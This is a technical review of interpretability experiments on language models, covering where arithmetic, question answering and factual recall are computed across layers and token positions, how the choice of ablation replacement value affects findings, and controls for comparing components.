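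Yan found the same boundary by copying the residual stream from the model's run on one sum into its run on another, either at the final position alone or at all the other positions. Below the boundary, copying the other positions made the model give the first sum's answer about 99% of the time, and copying the final position never did. Above it, copying the final position always produced the first sum's answer, and copying the other positions almost never did.

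Neither test shows that the model has finished adding by layer 17, because a final vector that held the two numbers separately would give the same results in both. However, Yan found that the upper layers represent digits of the result at the final position. Subtracting the direction for a 2 in the tens place and adding the one for a 5 should turn 423 into 453, and edits of this kind generally worked. The directions depend on the neighbouring digit, so those learned with one hundreds digit mostly failed with another until Yan rotated them to fit.

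The boundary applies to one model, one operation and one-token answers. In a longer answer, each new token might again require attention to earlier tokens.

### Making the other tokens wait

Yan's deletion leaves open what the other positions do before layer 17. For 42+20−15, the model could add the first two numbers at "20" and pass on the subtotal. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested this by taking away as much of the other positions' work as they could. Their reduced model has three stages:

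1. *Waiting.* In the first layers, no position gets any information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt.
2. *Transfer.* In the next few layers, the final position can attend to every token, while all the others can attend only to themselves and the first token of the text.
3. *Finishing alone.* In the remaining layers, the final position can also attend only to itself and the first token.

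Blocking attention would be the simple way to make tokens wait, but it also removes what they normally learn about the kind of expression they are in. Mamidanna and colleagues used *context-aware mean ablation* instead. After $w$ layers, they replaced the vector at each position $i$ with its average over other prompts $x'$ that have the same token there:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(w)} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\, h_i^{(w)}(x') \;\middle|\; x'_i = x_i \,\right]$$

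For "20" in the example, the average covers prompts with the same operators, 20 in second place and random numbers elsewhere. It keeps whatever the model works out about a 20 in that place, but contains nothing about the 42. (The next section compares replacement values. Four simpler ways of making the tokens wait all gave zero accuracy.)

For A+B+C, Llama-3-8B needed no information transfer between tokens in its first 15 layers, and transfer in the next two was enough. Those two, layers 15 and 16, are the last before Yan's boundary. The table gives the reduced model's accuracy on problems that the full model solves.

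| Task | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| A+B−C | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| A−B+C | 31.2% | 96.7% |
| A−B−C | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| A+B | 85.4% | 77.1% |
| A−B | 98.7% | 88.9% |
| A×B | 71.0% | 50.3% |
| A÷B | 88.7% | 77.9% |

The 31.2% is for a task on which the full Llama-3-8B is itself right only 30% of the time.

This is better evidence than anything in the factual recall experiments that a model can compute an answer at the final position. In the reduced model, no other position has information about more than one of the numbers, so the answer can't be computed elsewhere and then transferred. Transfer ends at layer 16, and the correct answer only begins to rank near the top of vocabulary projections around layer 24. Between those layers, almost the only processing still possible is by MLPs at the final position.

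It is less certain that the full model works this way. Mamidanna and colleagues left it intact and blocked the final position's attention to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Layer 15 mattered for every task and layer 16 for all but two. But layer 13 also mattered for A−B−C, which the reduced model solves without any transfer in that layer, so the full model seems to use at least one route that the reduced model does not use.

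The contrast with factual recall is also smaller than it looks. Averaging preserves anything the early layers compute from a number's own token, so early MLPs at "20" may still do something like subject enrichment for a one-token name. These sums don't require the model to combine several tokens first. Mamidanna and colleagues did not test Qwen or Gemma, which split numbers into digits.

The reduced model's accuracy depends on the wording of the prompt. It was right every time on "The sum of A and B is", but at most 2% of the time on short word problems about cookies and on lines of Python. The full model solves nearly all of these. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these prompts need additional components. A number's value may first pass to a nearby word such as "cookies", a route that the reduced model blocks.

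Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, needed seven or eight layers of transfer. Even then, the reduced versions solved only 44% to 79% of the two-number problems that the full models got right.

### Moving a question into another prompt

To answer a question about a story, a language model needs both the question and the matching detail at the final position. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested whether the two arrive there at different depths by copying the final position's residual-stream vector from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt could contain a story about Alice in London and a question about the city, while the second contains a story about Bob in Paris and a question about the character.

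In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the result depended on the layer they copied:

- Before layer 13, the copy had no effect and the model answered "Bob".
- At layers 15 and 16, the model answered "Paris", applying the first prompt's question to the second prompt's story. It did this as accurately as it normally answers.
- After layer 27, the model answered "London".

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result *request patching*. At those layers, the final vector carries the question but nothing from the first story that affects the answer. Yan used the same kind of patch, so the depths are roughly comparable. The final vector determines the answer from about halfway up the model, but here the story's tokens still matter until about layer 27.

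The result holds across many tasks and models. Variengien and Winsor built 15 tasks, including translation, code and factual recall, and ran them on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 combinations of task and model in which the model was normally more than 70% accurate. In 98 of these, the patched model gave the intended answer at least 70% of the probability that the correct answer normally has. Patching also worked between prompts that put the question before the story and prompts that put it after, so the vector seems to encode the question's content more than its phrasing or position. The clearest exception was matching random strings, where patching had no such effect in the larger models.

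In a post about the project, Alexandre Variengien warns against treating the patched layer as the place where the model processes the question. The model may do that at the question's tokens and only copy the result to the final position.

Roles are less clearly divided among individual attention heads than among layers. In Pythia-2.8b, one head contributed directly to the answer on city questions only for a particular city, such as Cusco. Ablating such a head would hardly change the average over many cities, even if the head mattered a lot for one of them.

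Request patching can also undo the effect of distracting text. Variengien and Winsor inserted text that led Pythia-12b to name a city other than the one in the story, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Copying in the final vector from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. The distracting text therefore seems to have changed the request at the final position while leaving the story's tokens usable.

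### Choosing between two words in the prompt

Request patching copies the whole vector, so it can't separate attention from MLPs. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, patched the two separately in a 36-layer Qwen3 model. The paper mainly studies how the model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, but in this experiment the model only had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner or becoming a top chef, is short-term or long-term.

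Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 160 pairs of prompts and restored one module's clean output at a time at the final position. On a scale where 1 is full recovery of the logit difference, attention peaked at 0.308 (layer 24) and MLPs at 0.131 (layer 27). Patching the whole residual stream at that position had no measurable effect up to layer 19 and recovered about 80% of the difference by layer 27. The researchers had expected the MLPs to lower the wrong answer's logit, but the MLPs with the most consistent effects mostly raised the right answer's logit, as attention did.

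Attention may have an advantage in this task because the question contains both "short" and "long", so a head could make the right answer more likely by copying it. A head couldn't do this with a prompt about the Space Needle that doesn't contain "Seattle". Restoring one module at a time also misses MLPs that only have an effect together.

Another weakness of the task, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out, is that the long-term goals often include words like "top" and "professional", so some of these modules may respond to words about achievement more than to time. But the layer-24 attention module also had the largest effect in their experiments on choosing between rewards, where the prompts stated dates and sums of money. The most important MLPs in those experiments were in layers 31 and 35.

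### Facts that the prompt already states

Many AI systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can then take "Seattle" from the text instead of recalling it. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested whether two older models, Llama 2 (7B) and Phi-2, do this. They had GPT-4 write a short passage for each of 1,209 factual prompts that contained the answer exactly once.

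Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both models. Blocking its attention to the answer in the passage lowered the probability by 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2.

Wadhwa and colleagues also ran causal tracing on 50 prompts. In Llama 2, the average indirect effect of MLPs at the subject position was 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one. This comparison isn't quite fair because they corrupted only the subject in the first case but the subject and the whole passage in the second, so the restored MLPs had more corruption to undo. The passages also agreed with what the models had learned, so we can't tell from a correct answer which source the model used.

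Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, avoid the second problem by using false passages, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. They tested vision-language models, which accept text and images, and kept only facts that each model could recall without the passage. The prompt gives the passage, then the entity (as a name or an image), then the question, so the vector at the name can depend on the passage.

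When the prompt gave a name, Gemma-3-12B mostly answered from the passage. Ablating the MLPs at the name, five layers at a time, made little difference to this preference. These MLPs might have a weak effect whenever there is a passage, or something in the passage might change what they add.

To find out, Paraselli and colleagues blocked the name's tokens from attending to the passage, starting from the first layer. The models' preference shifted strongly towards the remembered answer, even though the final position could still attend to the passage. Most of this shift came through the MLPs at the name, according to a control described in a later section. Early attention from the name to the passage therefore seems to reduce how much of the stored fact these MLPs add.

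This could also explain the small knockout effect in Llama 2. If the subject's vector contains less of the stored fact when a passage is present, cutting the final position off from that vector has little effect. But Paraselli and colleagues studied only passages that contradict the model's memory, and it isn't clear whether passages that agree with it do the same.

### An image in place of a name

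A vision-language model turns an image into a series of vectors, which most such models feed into the language model as extra tokens. *Too Late to Recall* tests 14 vision-language models on factual questions about entities shown in pictures, and compares their accuracy with that of the same models or their text-only counterparts when the entity is named instead. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures, even though the comparison includes only pictures that the model identified correctly. LLaVA-MORE-8B, for example, answered 23% of the questions correctly, against 41% for the text model it was built from.

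The text models all had the usual two processing sites, an early one at the entity's tokens and a later one at the final position. When given images, three LLaVA-style models used only the final-position site, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both.

A possible reason is that the vectors in the LLaVA-style models don't clearly represent a pictured object until they have passed the early MLPs that would retrieve facts about it. Linear classifiers could identify the object from the early layers of Gemma and Qwen, but did so poorly in the LLaVA-style models until the middle-to-late layers.

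If those MLPs' contribution is what is missing, supplying it should help. For each LLaVA-style model, the study took 100 questions that the model got wrong and its text model got right. It then copied the text model's MLP outputs at the entity's name into the early layers of the vision model:

| Intervention | Share of the accuracy gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Text model's MLP outputs, at a selected position | 35% |
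| Text model's MLP outputs, at a random position | 16% |
| The vision model's own later image vectors, copied into earlier layers | 13% |

The result supports the explanation, but the comparison with random positions slightly favours the selected position. The study used gradients to select the position where the copied outputs would most favour the text model's next token, so the selection used information about the desired output. The other 65% of the gap is also unexplained. Some of it may arise because training on images changed the language model, so the copied outputs no longer fit it exactly.

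Several of the models answered more accurately when they first reasoned in writing. Accuracy rose from 28% to 43% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 36% to 48% in Pixtral-12B, but fell from 19% to 18% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A plausible reason for the gains is that once a model writes out the entity's name, it can process the name as text.

Pictures also change how often a model gives its remembered answer when a passage contradicts that answer. Paraselli and colleagues measured this for three kinds of fact: a celebrity's occupation, a building's country and an artwork's artist. The ranges below cover all three.

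| Model | Entity named in text | Entity shown in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% to 10% | 25% to 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% to 26% | 35% to 61% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% to 89% | 75% to 99% |

With images, ablating early-to-middle MLPs at the entity's tokens clearly moved the answers towards the passage. Blocking those tokens from attending to the passage changed little. Paraselli and colleagues infer that the models recognise the pictured entity too late for the passage to reduce what the MLPs add. To test this, they copied image vectors from later layers into the first layer. The models then gave the remembered answer about as rarely as they did with names.

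Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are slow here, although *Too Late to Recall* finds that both recognise pictured entities early. These findings could both be true, because the early MLPs may be able to retrieve a fact from an image vector before it resembles the name in the passage closely enough for attention to match the two.

The pattern has exceptions. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference of this kind between names and images, and passages reduced the MLPs' effect for both. For birth years, the models mostly followed the passage in either case, and ablating these MLPs didn't move their answers towards it.

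### Routes through the tokens in between

Prompt order also affects accuracy on questions about what an image shows. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) compares placing the same question before the image, after it, and in both places. On a benchmark that requires four correct answers per group, Qwen3-VL-8B got 27.0% of groups right with the question first, 35.1% with it last, and 35.0% with it in both places.

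They then used attention knockout in all 36 layers on 250 yes/no items. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from baselines of 57.6% with the question first and 58.8% with the question last.

| What the final position can't attend to | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| The question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| The image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text of the same length | +0.4 | −0.8 |

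Guessing would give about 50%, so the 5.6 points are more than half of what the model had to lose.

When the question comes last, the model may still use the image despite the zero for it, because the question's tokens can attend to the image and the final position can get visual information from them. When the question comes first, the image's tokens can take in the question in the same way. Abhinandan and colleagues also describe relay tokens, such as those of the closing instruction to answer yes or no, which can pass on the question's content. The knockout left these indirect routes open even though it covered every layer.

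Abhinandan and colleagues also tried a wider block in the question-first prompts, which stopped both the relay tokens and the final position from attending to the image. The drop in accuracy grew from 9.6 to 20.4 points. That would leave accuracy at about 37%, well below chance, so the wider block probably disrupts more than the route it was meant to close. They treat this result only as supporting evidence.

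## What to put in place of a removed output

An experimenter who removes a module's output has to put some vector in its place for the later modules to use. Most of the ablations described so far used zeros, the simplest choice. Other values can make the same module look several times less important, and they also change how much the last subject token seems to stand out from other tokens.

### Why zero is not neutral

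A module's output has a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average output over some set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is the difference between the output for prompt $x$ and that average. Only $\delta(x)$ can distinguish a prompt about the Space Needle from one about the Colosseum. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare ablation methods. Zero ablation removes both parts, while replacing the output with $\mu$ removes only $\delta(x)$.

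Removing a module's average output, $\mu$, can itself disrupt the model, because later modules were trained with $\mu$ always present in the residual stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name, suggests that later components may rely on the average as an "implicit bias term". If a module's average output is large and its output varies little, most of the effect of zeroing that output may be unrelated to the prompt.

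Replacing an output with zero would be closer to neutral in a model trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes components during training. But Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that dropout also encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes that computation harder to locate.

The size of the problem depends on the model. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that attention outputs in all four sizes of GPT-2 share a common direction in every layer, while the Llama-2 models show much less of this bias. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small sets of units with zeros and with average values, and compared the resulting drops in performance. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and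 Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

Two studies of newer models found similarly close agreement between zero and mean ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated sets of heads and MLPs in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on a school mathematics test by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages. Even when the overall drops are similar, the two methods may pick out different components. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) searched for circuits with each method and found circuits of similar size but with different members.

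The choice of replacement matters most in GPT-2, which is also the source of much of the evidence on factual recall. Geva and colleagues got an 88% fall in related words by zeroing early MLPs, but part of that fall may come from removing the MLPs' average output. Their much smaller figure for attention has the same weakness, so the ranking of the two modules is probably more reliable than either figure. Few studies of GPT-2 check whether the choice of replacement affects their results. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed heads in GPT-2 small and lists the lack of a comparison with mean or resampled values as a limitation.

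### Mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation

Let $A(x)$ be the output of component $A$ on prompt $x$, and let $D$ be the set of prompts under study, for example one-line facts about landmarks. The methods differ in what they put in place of $A(x)$:

| Method | Replacement | For an MLP output at "Needle" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The zero vector |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim D}[A(X')]$ | The average output at the same position over many prompts |
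| Resample | $A(X')$, with $X'$ drawn at random from $D$ | The output from a random other prompt |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | The output from a matched prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | A constant trained to do as little damage as possible |

In counterfactual ablation, $\pi$ maps each prompt to a second prompt that has most of the same words but lacks the information under study. Resample and counterfactual ablation are both forms of activation patching and differ only in how the experimenter chooses the second prompt.

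The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. *Interpretability in the Wild* studied sentences in which one of two names appears twice, but took its averages over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the original sentences would have kept whatever they have in common, including information that helps with the task.

Li and Janson call a method a *total* ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation is *partial*, because the matched prompt shares words with the original and its activations can reveal some of the answer. The averages that Mamidanna and colleagues used for arithmetic are also partial, since they depend on the token at each position. Causal tracing is partial too, because it adds noise to the original embedding instead of replacing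 it.

### Deleting information and inserting the wrong information

Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can harm the answer. The model can lose information it was using (*deletion*), or the new value can introduce wrong information (*spoofing*).

They illustrate the difference with a model that has only two possible inputs and relies on a single component to distinguish them. If the answers are "Seattle" and "Rome" and the component's information disappears, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured as KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another), is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the model gives the wrong city a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. The original information is missing in both cases, so spoofing causes all the loss above 0.69.

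Spoofing can also give later modules contradictory inputs. If an MLP output at "Needle" comes from a prompt about the Colosseum while the other modules' outputs still represent the Space Needle, later modules receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their own outputs may be meaningless.

Many papers object to zeros as "off-distribution", meaning that such values never occurred in training. Li and Janson find this objection too blunt, because almost any intervention creates a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, and some of these combinations are harmless. A natural value can also spoof, as in the two-city example. This may be why Guo, Du and Chen did more damage by swapping an MLP's output than by zeroing it.

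### The constant that does the least damage

If the aim is to measure deletion alone, the best replacement is the one that causes the least spoofing. Li and Janson define the expected loss for a constant $a$ as

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(M(X)\,\|\,M_A(X, a)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the normal prediction and $M_A(X,a)$ is the prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$. The optimal constant is

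$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

No total ablation can have a lower expected loss. Take any replacement $R$, fixed or random, that is independent of the prompt. Its expected loss is the average of $g(R)$ over the values that $R$ can take. Each of these is at least $g(a^*)$, so their average is too:

$$\mathbb{E}_R[\,g(R)\,] \;\ge\; g(a^*)$$

The argument needs the independence. A replacement that varied with the prompt could carry information about it and do better than any constant.

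There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would be optimal if the model's output depended linearly on the component and the loss were a squared error, but neither is true for a language model.

They compared the methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately. The table shows the ratio of the optimal-ablation loss to each method's loss for the median component. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaced the names in the sentence with random other names.

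| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing the output hurts performance about nine times as much as replacing it with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, because the constant provides no more information about the prompt than zero does. They compare other methods against counterfactual ablation because it was probably the best earlier measure of deletion where a good matched prompt exists.

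Despite the 88.9% figure, the two methods differ greatly for some components. Averaged over all components, the loss is 0.0296 with counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. Most components must therefore give similar results under both methods, while a few raise the loss much more when they carry another sentence's names. These may be the components that pass on the names, where spoofing would be worst.

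Training a constant might make components produce the right behaviour when they don't normally do so. Li and Janson checked this by replacing everything outside a circuit with trained constants. Randomly chosen circuits had a loss of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for circuits selected to perform the task, so the constants can't do the task by themselves. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation might still activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, but they think such mechanisms are unlikely to be common in complex tasks. They also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because if a component normally carries exact information about the prompt, there may be no value that later modules treat as "unknown".

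### Repeating causal tracing with a learned constant

Causal tracing also depends on a replacement value, because the corrupted run has to hide the subject. Meng and colleagues used noise to do this, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly weaker noise, the model can still give the right answer.

Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, replacing the embeddings of the subject's tokens with a learned constant. They trained the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. On the test prompts, the correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored attention or MLP outputs in windows of five layers and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered.

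| Restored outputs | Recovery with noise | Recovery with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the final position, peak window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the final position, average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLPs at all the subject's tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| MLPs at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

At the final position, the important attention modules stand out much more. The 42.6% comes from layers 30 to 34 of 48, while the small effects in the middle layers almost vanish. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recover more than 8% on their own, so the experimenter can find them without using windows. These layers also fit the knockout results, where the final position gets information about the subject in the middle-upper layers.

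The contrast with the middle layers is more convincing than the height of the 42.6% peak. Li and Janson trained the constant to maximize the model's performance with the tested outputs restored, while nobody tunes the noise this way, so some of the higher peak could come from the training. But the same kind of training didn't raise the middle layers, so it doesn't create recovery everywhere.

The last subject token matters less with the constant than with noise. Restoring MLPs at that token alone recovers 57% as much as restoring them at all the subject's tokens when noise is used, but only 32% as much with the constant. The MLPs matter about as much overall, but their effect is spread over more of the name. This may be because noise, unlike the constant, leaves traces of the earlier tokens, which the model can combine with the restored outputs at the last one.

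Restoring attention at the subject's tokens in windows of nine layers had slightly positive effects almost everywhere from layer 0 to 30 with noise, but strong effects in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30 with the constant. Using noise may therefore explain some of the earlier contrast between GPT-2 XL, which seemed to rely little on early attention at the subject position, and GPT-J and Qwen. However, the earlier test restored attention only at the last subject token, while this one restored it at all of them.

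### Noise or another subject

The other alternative to noise is to swap in a different subject, which also made the last subject token less prominent in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda, who ran that test, found some signs in the name-completion task that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms.

GPT-2 small has heads at the final position that attend to the correct name and copy it. In normal sentences, these heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads worked as usual and attended to the new correct name. When they added noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

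They then restored the clean outputs of the earlier heads that normally steer this attention. This brought back the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery) but only 0.49 after noise. A head can therefore seem less important in a noised run because the components that depend on it no longer work properly.

Noise can also change which components an experiment finds. When GPT-2 small had to complete a date range with a later year, noise and swapping found mostly different heads. The heads found by swapping included four that earlier studies had identified with more elaborate methods, while the noise results were hard to interpret.

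However, swapping sometimes gives a sharper peak than noise. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at the final position of GPT-J during addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda recommend noise only when there is no suitable substitute to swap in, for instance because the names have different numbers of tokens.

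The results also depend on which words are corrupted. Corrupting the repeated name revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, regardless of the method and metric, while corrupting the first two names revealed all three in most cases.

### A circuit score that falls to zero

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit can still do the task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) applied this test to a circuit in Pythia-2.8b that recalls whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball.

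The circuit never gave the right answer under resample ablation, but it did far better under mean ablation. Ablating the whole model showed why. Mean ablation gave an accuracy of about 33%, which is chance. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the second prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and its activations pushed the model towards that sport. A score below chance is a clear sign of spoofing, since a model that had only lost information would still guess right a third of the time.

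The 0% doesn't refute the circuit. As Miller and colleagues note, the original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate every component the task needs. But a reader who saw only the resampling result would probably reject the circuit.

The score for the best-known circuit, which completes names in GPT-2 small, also depends on the ablation method. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference when the heads outside it are mean-ablated. Miller and colleagues found lower scores with resampling. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated individual connections, rather than whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

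Li and Janson attribute some of this circuit's poor scores to spoofing. Under the other methods they tested, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less loss than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. The handmade circuit may therefore be nearly as good as its discoverers thought, and misleading values from outside the circuit may have worsened its earlier scores.

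### Matching the value to the question

Miller and colleagues instead see this sensitivity as evidence that the ablation partly defines the task. They argue that a set of prompts therefore has no correct circuit until the researcher has chosen a replacement. In the name task, zero ablation also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that compute it. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only needs the components that select the right name.

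Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys the position information, while resampling puts identical information back. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit thus depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task. Earlier researchers had tested three automated search methods based on resampling against a "true" circuit defined by zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the circuit by resampling too and made every method ablate individual connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

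This argument also applies to optimal ablation. The constant $a^*$ does the least damage only for a particular set of prompts $D$. Suppose every prompt in $D$ asks for a city. The constant can then encode "a city comes next", and an MLP at the final position that promotes all cities equally will seem to contribute nothing. If $D$ also includes prompts about sports and languages, no single constant fits all of them, and the same MLP can seem important. Li and Janson's result identifies the best constant for a given set of prompts, but which prompts to use still depends on the question.

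| Question | Suitable replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need this output at all, including the part that never varies? | Zero | The effect may come mostly from the missing average |
| Does the answer depend on what this output says about the particular prompt? | The optimal constant, or the mean as a cheaper approximation | Anything the chosen prompts have in common stays in place |
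| Which modules carry the difference between two subjects, or between two relations? | The output from a matched prompt | The test misses what both prompts share, and the new value promotes a specific wrong answer |
| How does the model cope when this output comes from an unrelated prompt? | The output from a random prompt | Deletion and spoofing are hard to separate |
| Where does information about the subject pass if no matching subject exists? | A learned constant for the subject's embeddings, or noise | Training may favour the tested module, and noise may disrupt the modules that depend on it |

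## Controls for comparing positions

Studies of factual recall usually find that MLP modules matter most at the subject position and attention modules at the final position. A difference like this can also come from faulty code, a measure that misses small effects, or the subject being the first word of the prompt.

Huang ran several checks of this kind on single attention heads in GPT-2 small, and these checks repeatedly changed the conclusion. The study doesn't compare token positions, but the same checks apply to such comparisons.

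### Removing the intended output

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads. Each head produces its own vector $z$ at position $i$. The module joins these vectors end to end and multiplies them by a matrix $W_O$, the *output projection*:

$$a_i = [z_{i,1}, \ldots, z_{i,12}]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{12} z_{i,h}\,W_O^{(h)}$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the block of rows that multiplies head $h$'s vector. Setting $z_{i,h}$ to zero before the multiplication removes exactly one head. It is easier to write code that zeroes a head-sized slice of $a_i$ after the multiplication, but by then every entry of $a_i$ can contain contributions from all 12 heads. This deletes a little of each head and leaves most of head $h$ in place. Huang found the mistake in existing code.

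To measure the consequences of using the wrong method, Huang gave the model four random words, then the first three again, and scored the log-probability of the fourth. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured with the wrong method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured with the right one. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap.

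Zeroing a whole attention module avoids this error, but the effect of the ablation still depends on the architecture. In GPT-2, each layer's MLP takes in that layer's attention output, so zeroing attention also changes that MLP's input. In GPT-J, as Geva and colleagues note, the two modules run in parallel on the same input, so zeroing attention doesn't affect the MLP in the same layer.

Comparing positions also risks indexing errors. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama and Mistral models put a special start token before every text, while Qwen and Pythia models don't. Code that finds "Needle" in one family may therefore be off by one token in another, which printing the token at the chosen index would reveal. The causal mask allows two more tests. The code has a bug if an ablation at "Needle" changes the vectors at any earlier token, or if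 an ablation there in the last layer changes the answer.

### A measure with room to move

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and 0.0% of a set of simple additions, so its accuracy on the additions can't fall. Its accuracy on the copying examples falls only when an ablation makes another token the most likely, so the right word could lose a lot of probability without changing the score.

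Log-probability doesn't have this problem. Its average was −0.83 for copying, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%, and −7.44 for addition.

Factual recall experiments are especially prone to ceiling effects, because filtering out the prompts that the model gets wrong makes accuracy start at 100%. An ablation that does moderate damage at one position may then seem to have no effect, while one that does slightly more damage at another position clearly lowers accuracy.

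A score based on two answers has a different weakness, because it can change when the model starts giving neither answer. Paraselli and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of a remembered answer and a contradictory answer from a passage, and also counted how often the model gave neither. That rate stayed below 10% when they masked attention, but it rose in Ministral-3-8B when they ablated MLPs. They found the same trend after excluding those cases.

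### Matched draws and held-out prompts

If an experimenter measures 144 heads and reports the top five, those five will look important even if all the differences are noise. Huang therefore split the 200 copying examples in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and tested them on the second. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability on the second half by 0.412 on average.

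The comparison used 1,000 random sets of five heads, which had an average effect of 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which had an average effect of 0.051. No set in either group reached 0.412, so p = 0.001, about the lowest value that 1,000 draws can produce.

Matching the layers matters because three of the five heads were in the first layer and one was in the second, and damage that early can affect almost everything the model does later. Unmatched draws can also make a component look unimportant. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removing 18 random layers from a Qwen model raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) to 6.5 times the level reached by removing the 18 layers under study. In a test with six layers, results varied widely between random draws because some included critical early layers.

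Drawing matched controls from the same layer requires enough other components in that layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads in a reasoning model, but some late layers had too few other heads, so its control set partly overlapped with the heads under test. Whole modules can't be matched this way because each layer has only one attention module and one MLP. The closest match is the same module at another token.

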